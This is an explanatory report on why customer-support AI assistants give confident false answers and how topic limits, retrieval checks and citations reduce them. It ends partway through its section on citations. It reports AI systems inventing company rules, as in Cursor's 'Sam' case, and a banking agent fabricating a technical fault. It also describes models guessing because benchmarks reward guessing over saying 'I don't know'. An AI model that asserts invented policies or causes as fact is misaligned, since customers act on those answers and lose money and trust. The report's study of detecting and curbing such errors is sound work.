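# Confident False Answers from Customer-Facing AI: Topic Limits, Citations, Uncertainty Signals and Why Disclaimers Are Not Enough

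## How a support assistant comes to give a confident false answer

A support assistant is a language-model system that answers customers on a company's behalf, by chat, email or voice. Customers ask it about prices, refunds, accounts and their rights, and its wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as its right ones. Companies can limit the damage by restricting the assistant to questions that their documents answer, tying each statement to a source, estimating how doubtful an answer is, or passing the conversation to an employee. They can also warn customers about a particular doubtful answer, or give a disclaimer, a fixed notice that AI can make mistakes. How well these measures can work depends on what causes the false answers.

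In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the startup Anysphere, noticed that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes the sentence in full. Sam was a language model, and it had made up the rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* excerpts a New York Times report that the bot told several customers the same thing.

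Programmers who work on several machines at once said on Reddit that they were cancelling. A company representative corrected the statement there three hours later, when the story was already spreading. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, though Fisher adds that their cost cannot be known. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and said the company now labelled AI-written support emails.

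The real cause of the logouts was a software fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* relays The Register's account, which attributes them to a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it opened unwanted extra sessions. Anysphere had also just changed its session security, and eWeek attributes the logouts to that update. Sam's explanation was therefore close to a true one, which helps explain why even programmers believed it. The new label tells customers that a machine wrote the email, but it would not have made Sam's explanation true.

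### False answers and unsupported answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A statement can be one without being the other, and the difference matters a great deal in customer support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative definition, text without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Because a support assistant usually works from company documents, this report calls an answer grounded when the passages that the system supplied to the model support it.

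Suppose a customer buys headphones in a sale, opens them, and 35 days later asks the shop's assistant whether she can return them. The shop's policy page covers only unopened goods, within 30 days. The website also still has an old holiday page offering 60 days, but that offer expired before the purchase. The policy page leaves returns of opened goods undecided, so it would be a mistake to read it as a refusal. The shop may accept opened goods at a reduced refund, its staff may make exceptions, and faulty headphones may be treated differently. An honest assistant would reply that the current documents do not settle the question.

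The customer might get any of three replies. "Yes, you have 60 days" is false but grounded, because the holiday page supports it. "No, we never take back opened goods" has no support in either page, but it could be true if the staff do refuse them. "You can return opened goods within 45 days for store credit" also has no support, and it is false unless the shop happens to have such a rule. All three count as hallucinations under the definition above. Comparing the replies with the passages would expose the second and third but not the first, because its error is in the shop's own files.

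Researchers often distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination as well. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) define intrinsic hallucination as content that is unfaithful to the model's input, and extrinsic hallucination as content that is unfaithful to external, verifiable information. Journalists use "hallucination" more loosely. Fisher, for example, includes a Virgin Money chatbot that reprimanded a customer for using the word "Virgin". That was an embarrassing malfunction, but the bot asserted nothing false about the bank's products or rules.

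### From question to reply

Many support assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and a model then writes an answer from the passages found. The search and the writing can fail in different ways.

A support assistant can give a false answer because the customer left out a fact on which the answer depends, such as whether their headphones are broken. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their theory excludes such errors because nobody can detect them from the question and answer alone.

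The system then searches the company's pages. In a typical design, software has already split them into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. If no page covers the matter, the search still returns the closest passage, here the rule for unopened goods, and the model has to recognise that this passage does not answer the question.

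Models often fail to decline when they lack the information to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models on three sets of questions, one of which included questions that need several documents and lack one of them. The researchers compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline, just before it wrote its first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst. This leaning matched what the models then wrote in almost 98 percent of cases. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any given shop, but they do establish that models frequently answer when a document is missing.

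A search can also miss a page that exists. The word "sale" in the customer's question may bring up the shop's general terms of sale and push the returns page below the cut-off. The model then writes a careful answer based on the wrong passage.

The passages may be on the right subject but out of date. Similarity of meaning doesn't show whether a page is still valid, since an expired page about returns matches the subject as well as the current one. The holiday page may rank higher because it was written for people with late returns. Unless somebody deletes the page or the system filters by date, the model receives "60 days" as a current rule, and the customer gets a false answer even if every later step works correctly.

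Even when the model has the right passages, it can misstate them in its draft. Company policies are mostly conditions, and leaving out a single word can remove one. If the draft drops "unopened", the policy becomes a general 30-day rule, and the model tells the customer they are five days late under a rule that never applied to them. A worse mistake can happen when the model draws on two pages. It may combine the goods from one with the period from the other and produce a 60-day window for opened headphones, which the shop has never offered.

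Finally, the model writes the reply, which needs practical details to be useful, such as where to send the parcel or how long the refund takes. If the passages lack such a detail, the model may fill in a typical one. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI agent whose task was to get a colleague's approval for deleting some code repositories. The colleague asked something outside the task, and the agent answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate based on nothing it had received. A customer who reads a similarly invented "your refund will arrive in 1–2 weeks" cannot distinguish it from the sentences based on the policy page.

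Press reports do not describe how Anysphere built Sam, so nobody outside the company can tell exactly where the error arose. But Anysphere had not yet found the bug when the customer wrote in, so no document could have explained it. Sam produced an answer even though the correct one was not available.

### Why the model guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace this habit to the two stages in which developers make a language model. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The authors compare producing a true statement with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that errors in the sorting carry over to the writing:

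*e* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *e* is the share of the model's output that contains errors, and *m* is the share of statements it would misclassify in a test where half are valid and half are invalid. *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous candidates, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, a gap that pretraining tends to make small. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is close to zero. If the date never appeared in the training text, no pattern helps the model tell the right date from the wrong ones, so *m* approaches one half and the error rate approaches one. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

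According to a related theorem, a model's hallucination rate on such patternless facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A shop's return window is the same sort of fact. It may appear on only one web page, and 14, 28, 30 or 60 days would all be plausible. RAG is meant to supply these facts when a customer asks. When the search fails, the model has only the general pattern of what shops do to draw on.

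The second stage, post-training, should teach the model not to answer when it is unsure. But according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

Suppose two models take a test on the return windows of 100 shops. Both answer 60 correctly and can narrow each of the other 40 to four equally likely values. Model A answers "I don't know" to those 40. Model B picks one of the four values each time and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

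| Points for each wrong answer | Model A (declines 40) | Model B (guesses 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

Most benchmarks score answers as in the top row, where the model with 30 false answers wins. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. A deduction of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points to 75 percent, and 9 points to 90 percent.

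Real models show the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Scoring by accuracy alone would rank the older model higher.

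In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Their scores imply that the models answered between 28 and 47 percent of the questions wrongly. The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent, and its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. Both rates also fell for the other three models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the safer version. In a further test, the researchers told the models the scoring rule, which made it optimal to answer only above 75 percent confidence. Without the double check, all four models scored lower than if they had declined every question.

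Training on human feedback also seems to add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models' internal states carry information about whether a question has an answer. Components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, and components that favour declining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. They describe this as a failure of control, since the information is present but the model answers anyway.

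I would not lean too hard on any single one of these accounts.

The two papers by Kalai and colleagues prove that common scoring rewards guessing, but they assume from general practice, without measuring it, that developers build towards those scores. The work on model internals covers only small models. Still, the accounts are consistent with each other, and the one about scoring also applies to assistants with a search step. The 2025 paper points out that binary grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to yield a confident answer. A company can recreate this incentive itself if it judges its assistant by the share of conversations closed without an employee, because an answer with an invented return window then counts as a success until the customer tries to return the item.

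Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it only answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. But such a system would be of little use to most customers. In practice, a company deploying a support assistant has to decide how many questions it should leave unanswered to reduce false answers.

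### What published error rates measure

Laboratories publish error rates, and the rates on ordinary questions have become low. According to the system card for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, OpenAI takes prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and has a second model with web access look for factual errors in the replies. AIgazine reports that 0.8 percent of claims were wrong and 5.8 percent of responses had at least one major error. For GPT-5.5 Instant, which followed in 2026, OpenAI reported relative figures, which don't show how many errors remain. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, writes that OpenAI found 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

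Harder tests give very different results. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which includes a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model was wrong 12.1 percent of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2 percent of the time. In another test, the questions contained a false premise, and the model dealt with it honestly in 80 percent of cases. This test is relevant to support because a customer who has seen the holiday page may begin with a false premise such as "since I have 60 days". Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 reached a record accuracy of 57 percent on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. However, when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, which works out at more than a third of all the questions.

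Even on one kind of traffic, a model has no single error rate. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 4.5 percent of claims and 4.8 percent of responses. In the later GPT-5.2 comparison, according to AIgazine, the same model had errors in 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of responses. The figures presumably differ because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading.

A shop can't tell from these rates how often its assistant will be wrong about returns. The grader in OpenAI's test checks claims against the web, where a company's internal rules may be absent and its expired pages may still be online. The general tests also measure the model with whatever knowledge and search tools the laboratory gave it, while a support assistant depends on the shop's own files. The assistant may do better than the published figure if those files are complete and current, but far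 worse on questions where they are missing information or out of date. These errors also repeat, so an assistant that averages one wrong claim in a hundred could still wrongly tell every customer who asks about late returns that they have 60 days.

### When the company speaks about its own rules

People can check most of what a general chatbot tells them against other sources, but a customer who asks a shop about its own return policy has already gone to the authority on the subject. The customer could check the shop's website, but in the headphones case the 60 days came from there. The shop that gave the false answer can also remedy it by honouring the 60 days, and a tribunal can order it to pay, as one did after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds.

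Customers ask support questions so that they can act on the answers. Kalai and colleagues observe in their 2026 article that the harm an error does depends on its setting, and that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Errors in support answers tend to do more harm because money and deadlines depend on them. Someone who hears "60 days" may throw away the box, put off the return or buy a replacement, then learn at the counter that the shop won't accept the return. Cursor's customers responded within hours by cancelling.

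A false "no" causes losses that are harder to see. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that opened headphones can never be returned, the customer will probably keep them, and the shop will receive no return or complaint. Sam's invented rule was also a false "no", and it came to light because a customer posted it on Reddit, where other users and then the company saw it.

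## Limiting the assistant to questions its documents answer

A company that wants to stop its assistant from inventing rules can let it answer only when the company's own documents contain the answer. This is much stricter than keeping the assistant on topic, though people often call it that. An assistant can stay on topic and still invent a rule, as Sam did when it explained Cursor's logouts.

### Four limits on what the assistant may answer

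A company can limit its assistant to certain subjects, to questions its documents cover, to questions the retrieved passages are enough to answer, and to commitments the assistant has authority to make. These four limits are easy to confuse because an ordinary question falls within all of them. Small changes to the headphones case show how they differ.

Suppose the customer says that her ears have been ringing since she bought the headphones, and asks whether to see a doctor. The shop's assistant should decline to answer because the question is medical, however much medical text was in the model's training data. Companies often enforce subject limits with filters on incoming messages. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that questions customers and routes them to the right team. The assistant's filters block requests about unauthorised products, questions that probe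 internal processes and messages in languages other than English.

Her original question, whether she can return opened headphones after 35 days, is well within the shop's subjects, but no current page deals with opened goods. Such questions lower document coverage, which is the share of customers' questions that the company's current documents contain enough information to answer.

Now suppose the headphones are still sealed and she asks on day 20. The returns page answers her question, but if the search misses that page, the retrieved passages are insufficient and the model has no basis for a "yes".

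Finally, suppose she asks on day 31, with the box still sealed, and explains that she was in hospital. The search finds the returns page, which makes clear that the return period has ended, and the assistant can tell her so. But the shop may let only its staff grant an extra day, and an assistant that writes "I've made an exception for you" has made a commitment without authority. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which describes the development of a customer-support agent, groups such matters separately as "servicing rules", which include whether a decision can be reconsidered and which information staff may disclose.

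A question can also fail on coverage but pass on sufficiency. For example, the expired holiday page is sufficient for the answer "yes, 60 days", even though the shop's current documents don't answer the question.

### Measuring document coverage

Before deploying an assistant, a company can measure what share of customers' questions its documents answer, using questions from past emails, chat logs and call notes. A person who knows the documents checks each question in a random sample against all of them and assigns it one of four labels. The labeller shouldn't rely on the assistant's own search, because any page it missed would seem not to exist.

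Suppose the shop samples 400 questions and gets these results:

| Label | Example | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | Can I return sealed headphones on day 20? | 270 | None |
| Partly answered | Can I, and who pays the postage? (No page mentions postage.) | 58 | Add the missing part |
| Contradicted | How long do I have? (The website says 30 days, the app's help page 28.) | 12 | Settle the rule and correct the wrong page |
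| Absent | Can I return opened headphones? | 60 | Write a rule, or send these questions to staff |

Document coverage is then 270 out of 400, or 67.5 percent, with a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. *SURE-RAG* (2026) argues for distinguishing missing, partial and contradicting evidence, although all three lead to the same decision not to answer. The last column of the table shows the practical reason for a shop to distinguish them.

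A company can count the sessions in which its documents lack an answer, which shows how often customers run into a gap, or count the distinct unanswered questions, which shows how many pages it has to write. The two counts differ when questions recur. *AskALCF* (2026), on a support assistant for users of high-performance computers, analysed 1,229 logged sessions and found 927 distinct opening questions, one of which came up 33 times. Neither method counts customers who gave up before asking.

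Once an assistant is running, its operator needs to sort its failures by cause, which is hard. The AskALCF software tries to attribute each failed reply to missing knowledge, poor retrieval or a flaw in the prompt. At first it could not classify 900 of 2,174 replies. A better test of the retrieved passages cut that number to 309. Among the newly classified replies, missing knowledge (150) and poor retrieval (147) were about equally common, so a better search engine alone would have left about half of those two kinds of failure in place.

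Large companies have trouble finding out what their search misses. At JPMorgan Chase, nobody can label every relevant document in collections of millions of passages that change all the time. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank, describes an audit that lists the topics an answer already covers and has a model write five more questions about topics that might be missing. The audit then runs those questions through the same search and keeps any document that adds something new. On live traffic, human reviewers agreed that 73.9 percent of 180 documents found by the audit added information to the original answer. Each audited question takes 250 to 500 model calls, so the audit suits periodic samples but would be far too slow to run on every customer question.

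Employees often know rules that no document contains. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a way to find such rules by checking employees' past replies against the knowledge base. One employee, for example, had told a customer about a 96-hour period for status updates, and the check found no source for it. When no documented answer exists, an editor asks the responsible team what the rule is and writes it down. The shop could do the same for opened headphones if its staff agree on what they do.

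### Enforcing the limit

The first control is usually to route each message by its intent. A model or a simpler classifier determines whether the system should search the documents, look up the customer's order, decline, or involve an employee. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, a separate agent checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable and directs them to other help, such as a specialist team's phone line.

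If the question goes to the search, the software first filters out passages whose tags for product, region or dates of validity don't fit, then ranks the rest by similarity. This removes the holiday page, as long as someone gave it an end date.

Retiring old pages is safer than relying on the model to detect that they are out of date. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on the same questions with different sets of passages. All three were instructed to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1 percent of the questions. Setiawan then took a passage with the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, and put the passage among four that contained no answer. The models now answered 41.6 percent of the questions, and 63 percent of those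 answers repeated the planted error. The instruction made them check whether the passages contained an answer, and the altered passage did. An expired returns page poses the same risk because it is relevant and gives a complete but wrong answer.

The assistant's answers also depend on how the software divides the pages into passages. Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Grahak-Nyay*, built a chatbot on Indian consumer rights and found that fixed-length passages often split long answers and lost crucial information. They switched to putting one question and its answer in each passage. For the shop, that would keep "unopened" in the same passage as "30 days".

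For rules where a small change of wording is expensive, such as cancellation rights or refund deadlines, the company can use fixed text instead of having the model write the answer. The router identifies the question, and the software inserts a company-approved paragraph verbatim. The paragraph can still be out of date, or the router can choose the wrong one, but the model can't drop a condition from it.

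### When the passages are related but insufficient

The remaining control is to check that the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them. Passages may be sufficient only in combination, as when one page gives 30 days for sealed audio products and another lists headphones as audio products. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient.

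Applying this definition does not require the right answer, so software can do it while a customer waits. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced labels that matched human labels in 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can be sufficient and still be wrong, because the definition does not depend on the right answer.

Joren and colleagues then sorted models' answers by whether the passages had been sufficient. With sufficient passages, the larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did well but still made errors. With insufficient ones, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They were also right in 35 to 62 percent of these cases, partly because they had learned the answer in training and partly because they guessed correctly on yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore advise against declining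 every time the passages are insufficient. That advice makes sense for questions about films and sports, but less so for a shop's own rules, which the model probably never learned. If it guesses correctly that a customer can return an item, the problem goes unnoticed and the next customer may get a wrong answer.

Retrieved passages can make a model less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of the questions without them and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages made many of the questions answerable. More worryingly, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a finding from the same research that wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent without passages to 66.1 percent with insufficient ones.

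In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that retrieval can also help models decline questions they cannot answer. They gave 27 models access to a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the game Minecraft and asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. Without a search, the models correctly declined 17.1 percent of the time on average. With one search, they did so 56.4 percent of the time, perhaps because a list of similar items shows that the requested one is missing. But when the models could request up to two more searches, the figure fell to 46.4 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. One model declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after the first search, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

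Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at this. Some recent ones made a different mistake and answered that the item didn't exist, as one did when asked about copper horse armor in the game. A shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it told a customer who had bought newly launched headphones that the shop doesn't sell them.

Chen and colleagues gave the decision to a separate checker, which reads only the question and the passages before the answering model responds. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any passage offers an answer, and it uses a small language model to judge the passages as a whole. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages for the same case, it scores the sufficient set higher 83.7 percent of the time, against 78.4 percent for a leading commercial model asked directly. The check takes 36.5 milliseconds,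 so a shop could run it on every question. But it still ranks about one pair in six wrongly, and a shop has the harder task of judging a single set of passages with no other set to compare it to.

### Telling the model to stay within the passages

The simplest way to enforce the limit is an instruction in the prompt, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71 percent of the gaps with unsupported claims, and Llama 3.1 8B filled 90 percent. Adding one sentence, an instruction to answer only from the material and say which parts it did not cover, reduced the rates to 0 and 6 percent.

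After that, the models' main fault was overstating the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. If a shop's page says that it "usually" accepts opened goods, its assistant could promise that it always does. When Mohammadi had a stronger model grade the same answers, the share of covered parts with an added or strengthened claim rose from 2 to 17 percent for Claude Haiku and from 8 to 19 percent for Llama.

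*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction with the same Llama model in a chatbot on Indian consumer law, and it barely helped. Hallucinations per reply fell from 0.82 to 0.77, but the number of conversations with at least one rose from 18 to 19 out of 30. The legal chatbot held conversations of several turns and drafted letters, which leaves more room for invented details than the single questions and short reference texts in Mohammadi's test. The measurements are also rough, because only slightly more than half of what the automatic detector flagged was a real hallucination. Splitting the work among separately instructed roles, such as a receptionist and a paralegal, helped more than the instruction and lowered the rate to 0.42 per reply.

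Commercial products differ just as much. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products and asked each one 1,000 questions, three times each. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so each product had 54 chances to decline. Google's product answered 53 times despite an explicit instruction to decline in such cases. OpenAI's product had the same instruction and answered 12 times. The third product, from the authors' own company, CustomGPT.ai, answered 9 times without the instruction. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but this one ranks OpenAI first overall and includes full logs.

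When the three products did answer, they were right 97 to 98 percent of the time, so a buyer who compared them on that figure would have missed the difference between them. Google's product got 33 of its 53 unsupported answers right because the questions concerned public facts. It could hardly have guessed a shop's unwritten rule on opened headphones. A company can copy the method with little effort by regularly asking its assistant questions that it knows its documents don't answer.

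Instructions also need to give the assistant something truthful to say when it cannot answer. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports on banking agents that could not supply what a customer wanted, including a mortgage agent whose prompt mentioned only that rate information was "loading". The agent told the customer that the rate engine's synchronisation with the underwriting module was running late, but its prompt mentioned no such process. If the prompt had allowed it to say that it could not see the rates and to name someone who could, it would have had less reason to invent a fault.

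### LinkedIn's support system

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a working system that combines several of these controls and reports the lowest hallucination rate of any study discussed here.

The system draws on help articles, learning content and product documentation. Software regularly refreshes this material and tags each passage by product, language region and date. Each refresh creates a new snapshot, and the search uses only the latest one, so withdrawn articles stop appearing in answers without anyone having to delete them. The model, GPT-4o-mini, determines when to search and what to search for. The search combines keywords with similarity of meaning, and a second step reorders the results.

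The prompt also changes, usually every week. A model writes a group of candidate prompts, and the software tests them, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next group. Business rules stay fixed, and the software discards any prompt that violates one. Other models grade the answers for grounding, relevance and completeness, and these grades help determine which prompts are kept. The company releases new versions in stages and can return to the previous one. When an index becomes contaminated, the system can redirect searches to a known safe set of pages while engineers rebuild the index.

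To test the result, the team replayed 100 past support interactions several times in four set-ups, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Set-up | Answers with a hallucination | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Model decides when to search (first design) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Model decides when to search (second design) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full system | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to constraints that make the model answer from retrieved articles rather than from what it learned in training. Letting the model control the search made little difference by itself.

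They then ran a two-week experiment on live traffic, in which half the users got the new system and half got the old one, with its handwritten prompt and fixed search. The share of conversations that ended without an employee rose from 33.7 to 42.7 percent for product and technical questions, and from 61.9 to 66.6 percent for cancellations. When a conversation did need an employee, the new system chose the correct team 68.8 percent of the time, up from 38.2 percent. Customer satisfaction and complaints through the thumbs-down button did not get worse.

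### What "under 0.1 percent" rests on

One hundred interactions are very few for a claim about one answer in a thousand. If an assistant hallucinates with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no hallucination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

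If an assistant makes no errors in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate under 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Running each interaction several times adds less than it seems to. If one run gives a sound answer because the help article is clear, the next run probably will too. With *k* interactions, *m* runs of each, and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same interaction, the answers are equivalent to about *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Thirty runs of 100 interactions produce 3,000 answers, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 194, and the upper limit is 1.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent at a correlation of 0.1. More runs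 also don't test the assistant on any problems beyond those of the same 100 customers.

The improvement over the simpler set-ups is still probably real. If two equally good systems each handled 100 interactions once and made five errors in total, all five would come from one particular system only about 3 percent of the time, and the repeated runs make chance an even less likely explanation. The test therefore supports a large reduction in errors, though the remaining error rate could plausibly be 1 percent or more.

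The judge is another weak point. Its grades matched human labels in 87 percent of cases on a separate sample of 100 chats, but that figure covers several aspects of quality, so it does not measure how many hallucinations the judge misses. A judge that wrongly flagged even one sound answer in a hundred would have reported a hallucination rate of about 1 percent. This judge reported less than a tenth of that, so it flagged very few answers, and it is unclear how many hallucinations it missed. Mohammadi's result shows how many a judge can miss, since changing the judge raised the reported rate from 2 percent to 17. GPT-4.1 judges had also selected LinkedIn's prompts before a GPT-4.1 judge graded the final answers. This selection favours prompts that produce few hallucinations, but it equally favours prompts whose hallucinations the judge misses.

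Wang and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if it contains a factual claim that the retrieved articles don't support, so the shop's grounded but false "yes, you have 60 days" would pass. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team behind the British government's assistant also checks factual accuracy against GOV.UK sources, and scores it separately from grounding in the retrieved content. This can catch an answer that faithfully repeats the wrong page, but not an error in the guidance itself.

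The live experiment cannot fill these gaps, since it measured how conversations ended and not whether the answers were true.

### Whether narrow limits make the assistant useless

A manager might reasonably fear that an assistant with such limits will decline so often that customers stop using it. Some strict methods do make models decline often. Setiawan had a model answer both from the passages and from memory, and decline if the two answers conflicted. This cut answers based on the altered passages from 41.6 to 13.3 percent, but when the passages were correct, it also cut the share of questions answered from 79.3 to 33.4 percent. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained to decline. It recognised 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. In early runs of the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, a third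 of their own product's failures were cases where it refused to answer even though its search had found the answer.

All of these are refusals of questions that the documents answer, so they are evidence against crude checks but weak evidence about the limit itself. To separate the effect of a crude check from that of the limit, a company has to compare its answer rate, the share of questions that the assistant answers itself, with its document coverage. If the shop's coverage is 67.5 percent and its assistant answers 85 percent of questions in full, at least 17.5 percent of all questions get an answer that the current documents don't support. If it answers 50 percent, at least 17.5 percent of all questions go unanswered even though the documents cover them. A later section discusses how sure the assistant should be before it answers and how it passes a customer to an employee.

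GOV.UK Chat shows that a narrow assistant can answer most questions within its scope. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British technology ministry's official record of the tool, states that the assistant uses only GOV.UK content and that its prompt asks the model to ignore its training data. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes pilot users who phrased questions so ambiguously that the assistant gave no answer. The team let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. The shop's assistant would often do better to ask whether the customer has opened the box than to answer or refuse.

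A high answer rate does not show that the answers are good. The government's own testing found 90 percent accuracy. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports lower accuracy in a smaller test on tax alone. In one case, the chatbot told the user to check whether their income was over a threshold, but only after an opening line that read like a definitive answer. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* reports that replies took 10.7 seconds on average. Most users found that acceptable, but satisfaction was higher when the testers simulated faster replies.

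LinkedIn's more tightly constrained system also gave more complete answers than the simpler ones and resolved more conversations, though more than half of the product and technical conversations still went to an employee. Wang and colleagues point out that when no article exists, their constraints can prevent an invented answer but cannot supply a correct one. For that, someone has to write the article. If 25 of the 60 absent questions in the shop's sample concern opened goods, one paragraph on the returns page would raise coverage from 67.5 to nearly 74 percent, but the shop first has to decide what its rule on opened goods is.

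## Requiring citations and checking that they support the answer

An assistant can find the shop's current returns page and still leave out the condition that items must be unopened. Limiting it to questions its documents answer does not prevent this, because the mistake happens in the writing. If the assistant has to cite a passage for each statement, the company can use software to compare each statement with its passage before any reply goes out. Customers can also look up the cited rule, but they seldom do.

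### What a citation has to do

A citation in a support answer is fully reliable only if the source exists, is still in force, supports the exact statement, and is what the assistant based the statement on.

The easiest of these to guarantee is that the cited source exists. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles. A support assistant avoids this if the model only picks the number of a retrieved passage and the software fills in the link. Whether the source is still in force depends on how well the shop retires its old pages.

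Checking that a citation supports the exact statement is a stricter test than checking that it covers the right subject. The sentence "We accept returns of unopened goods within 30 days" supports "You can return your sealed headphones on day 20", but not "You can return headphones within 30 days". If the answer only links to a long page of terms, the customer has to find the relevant sentence. Quoting that sentence next to the answer makes it much easier to notice that the answer left out "unopened". The software should copy the quotation from the page, since a model that retypes it could drop the same word again. Some links open the page at a particular sentence, which is a compromise between linking to the whole page and quoting it.

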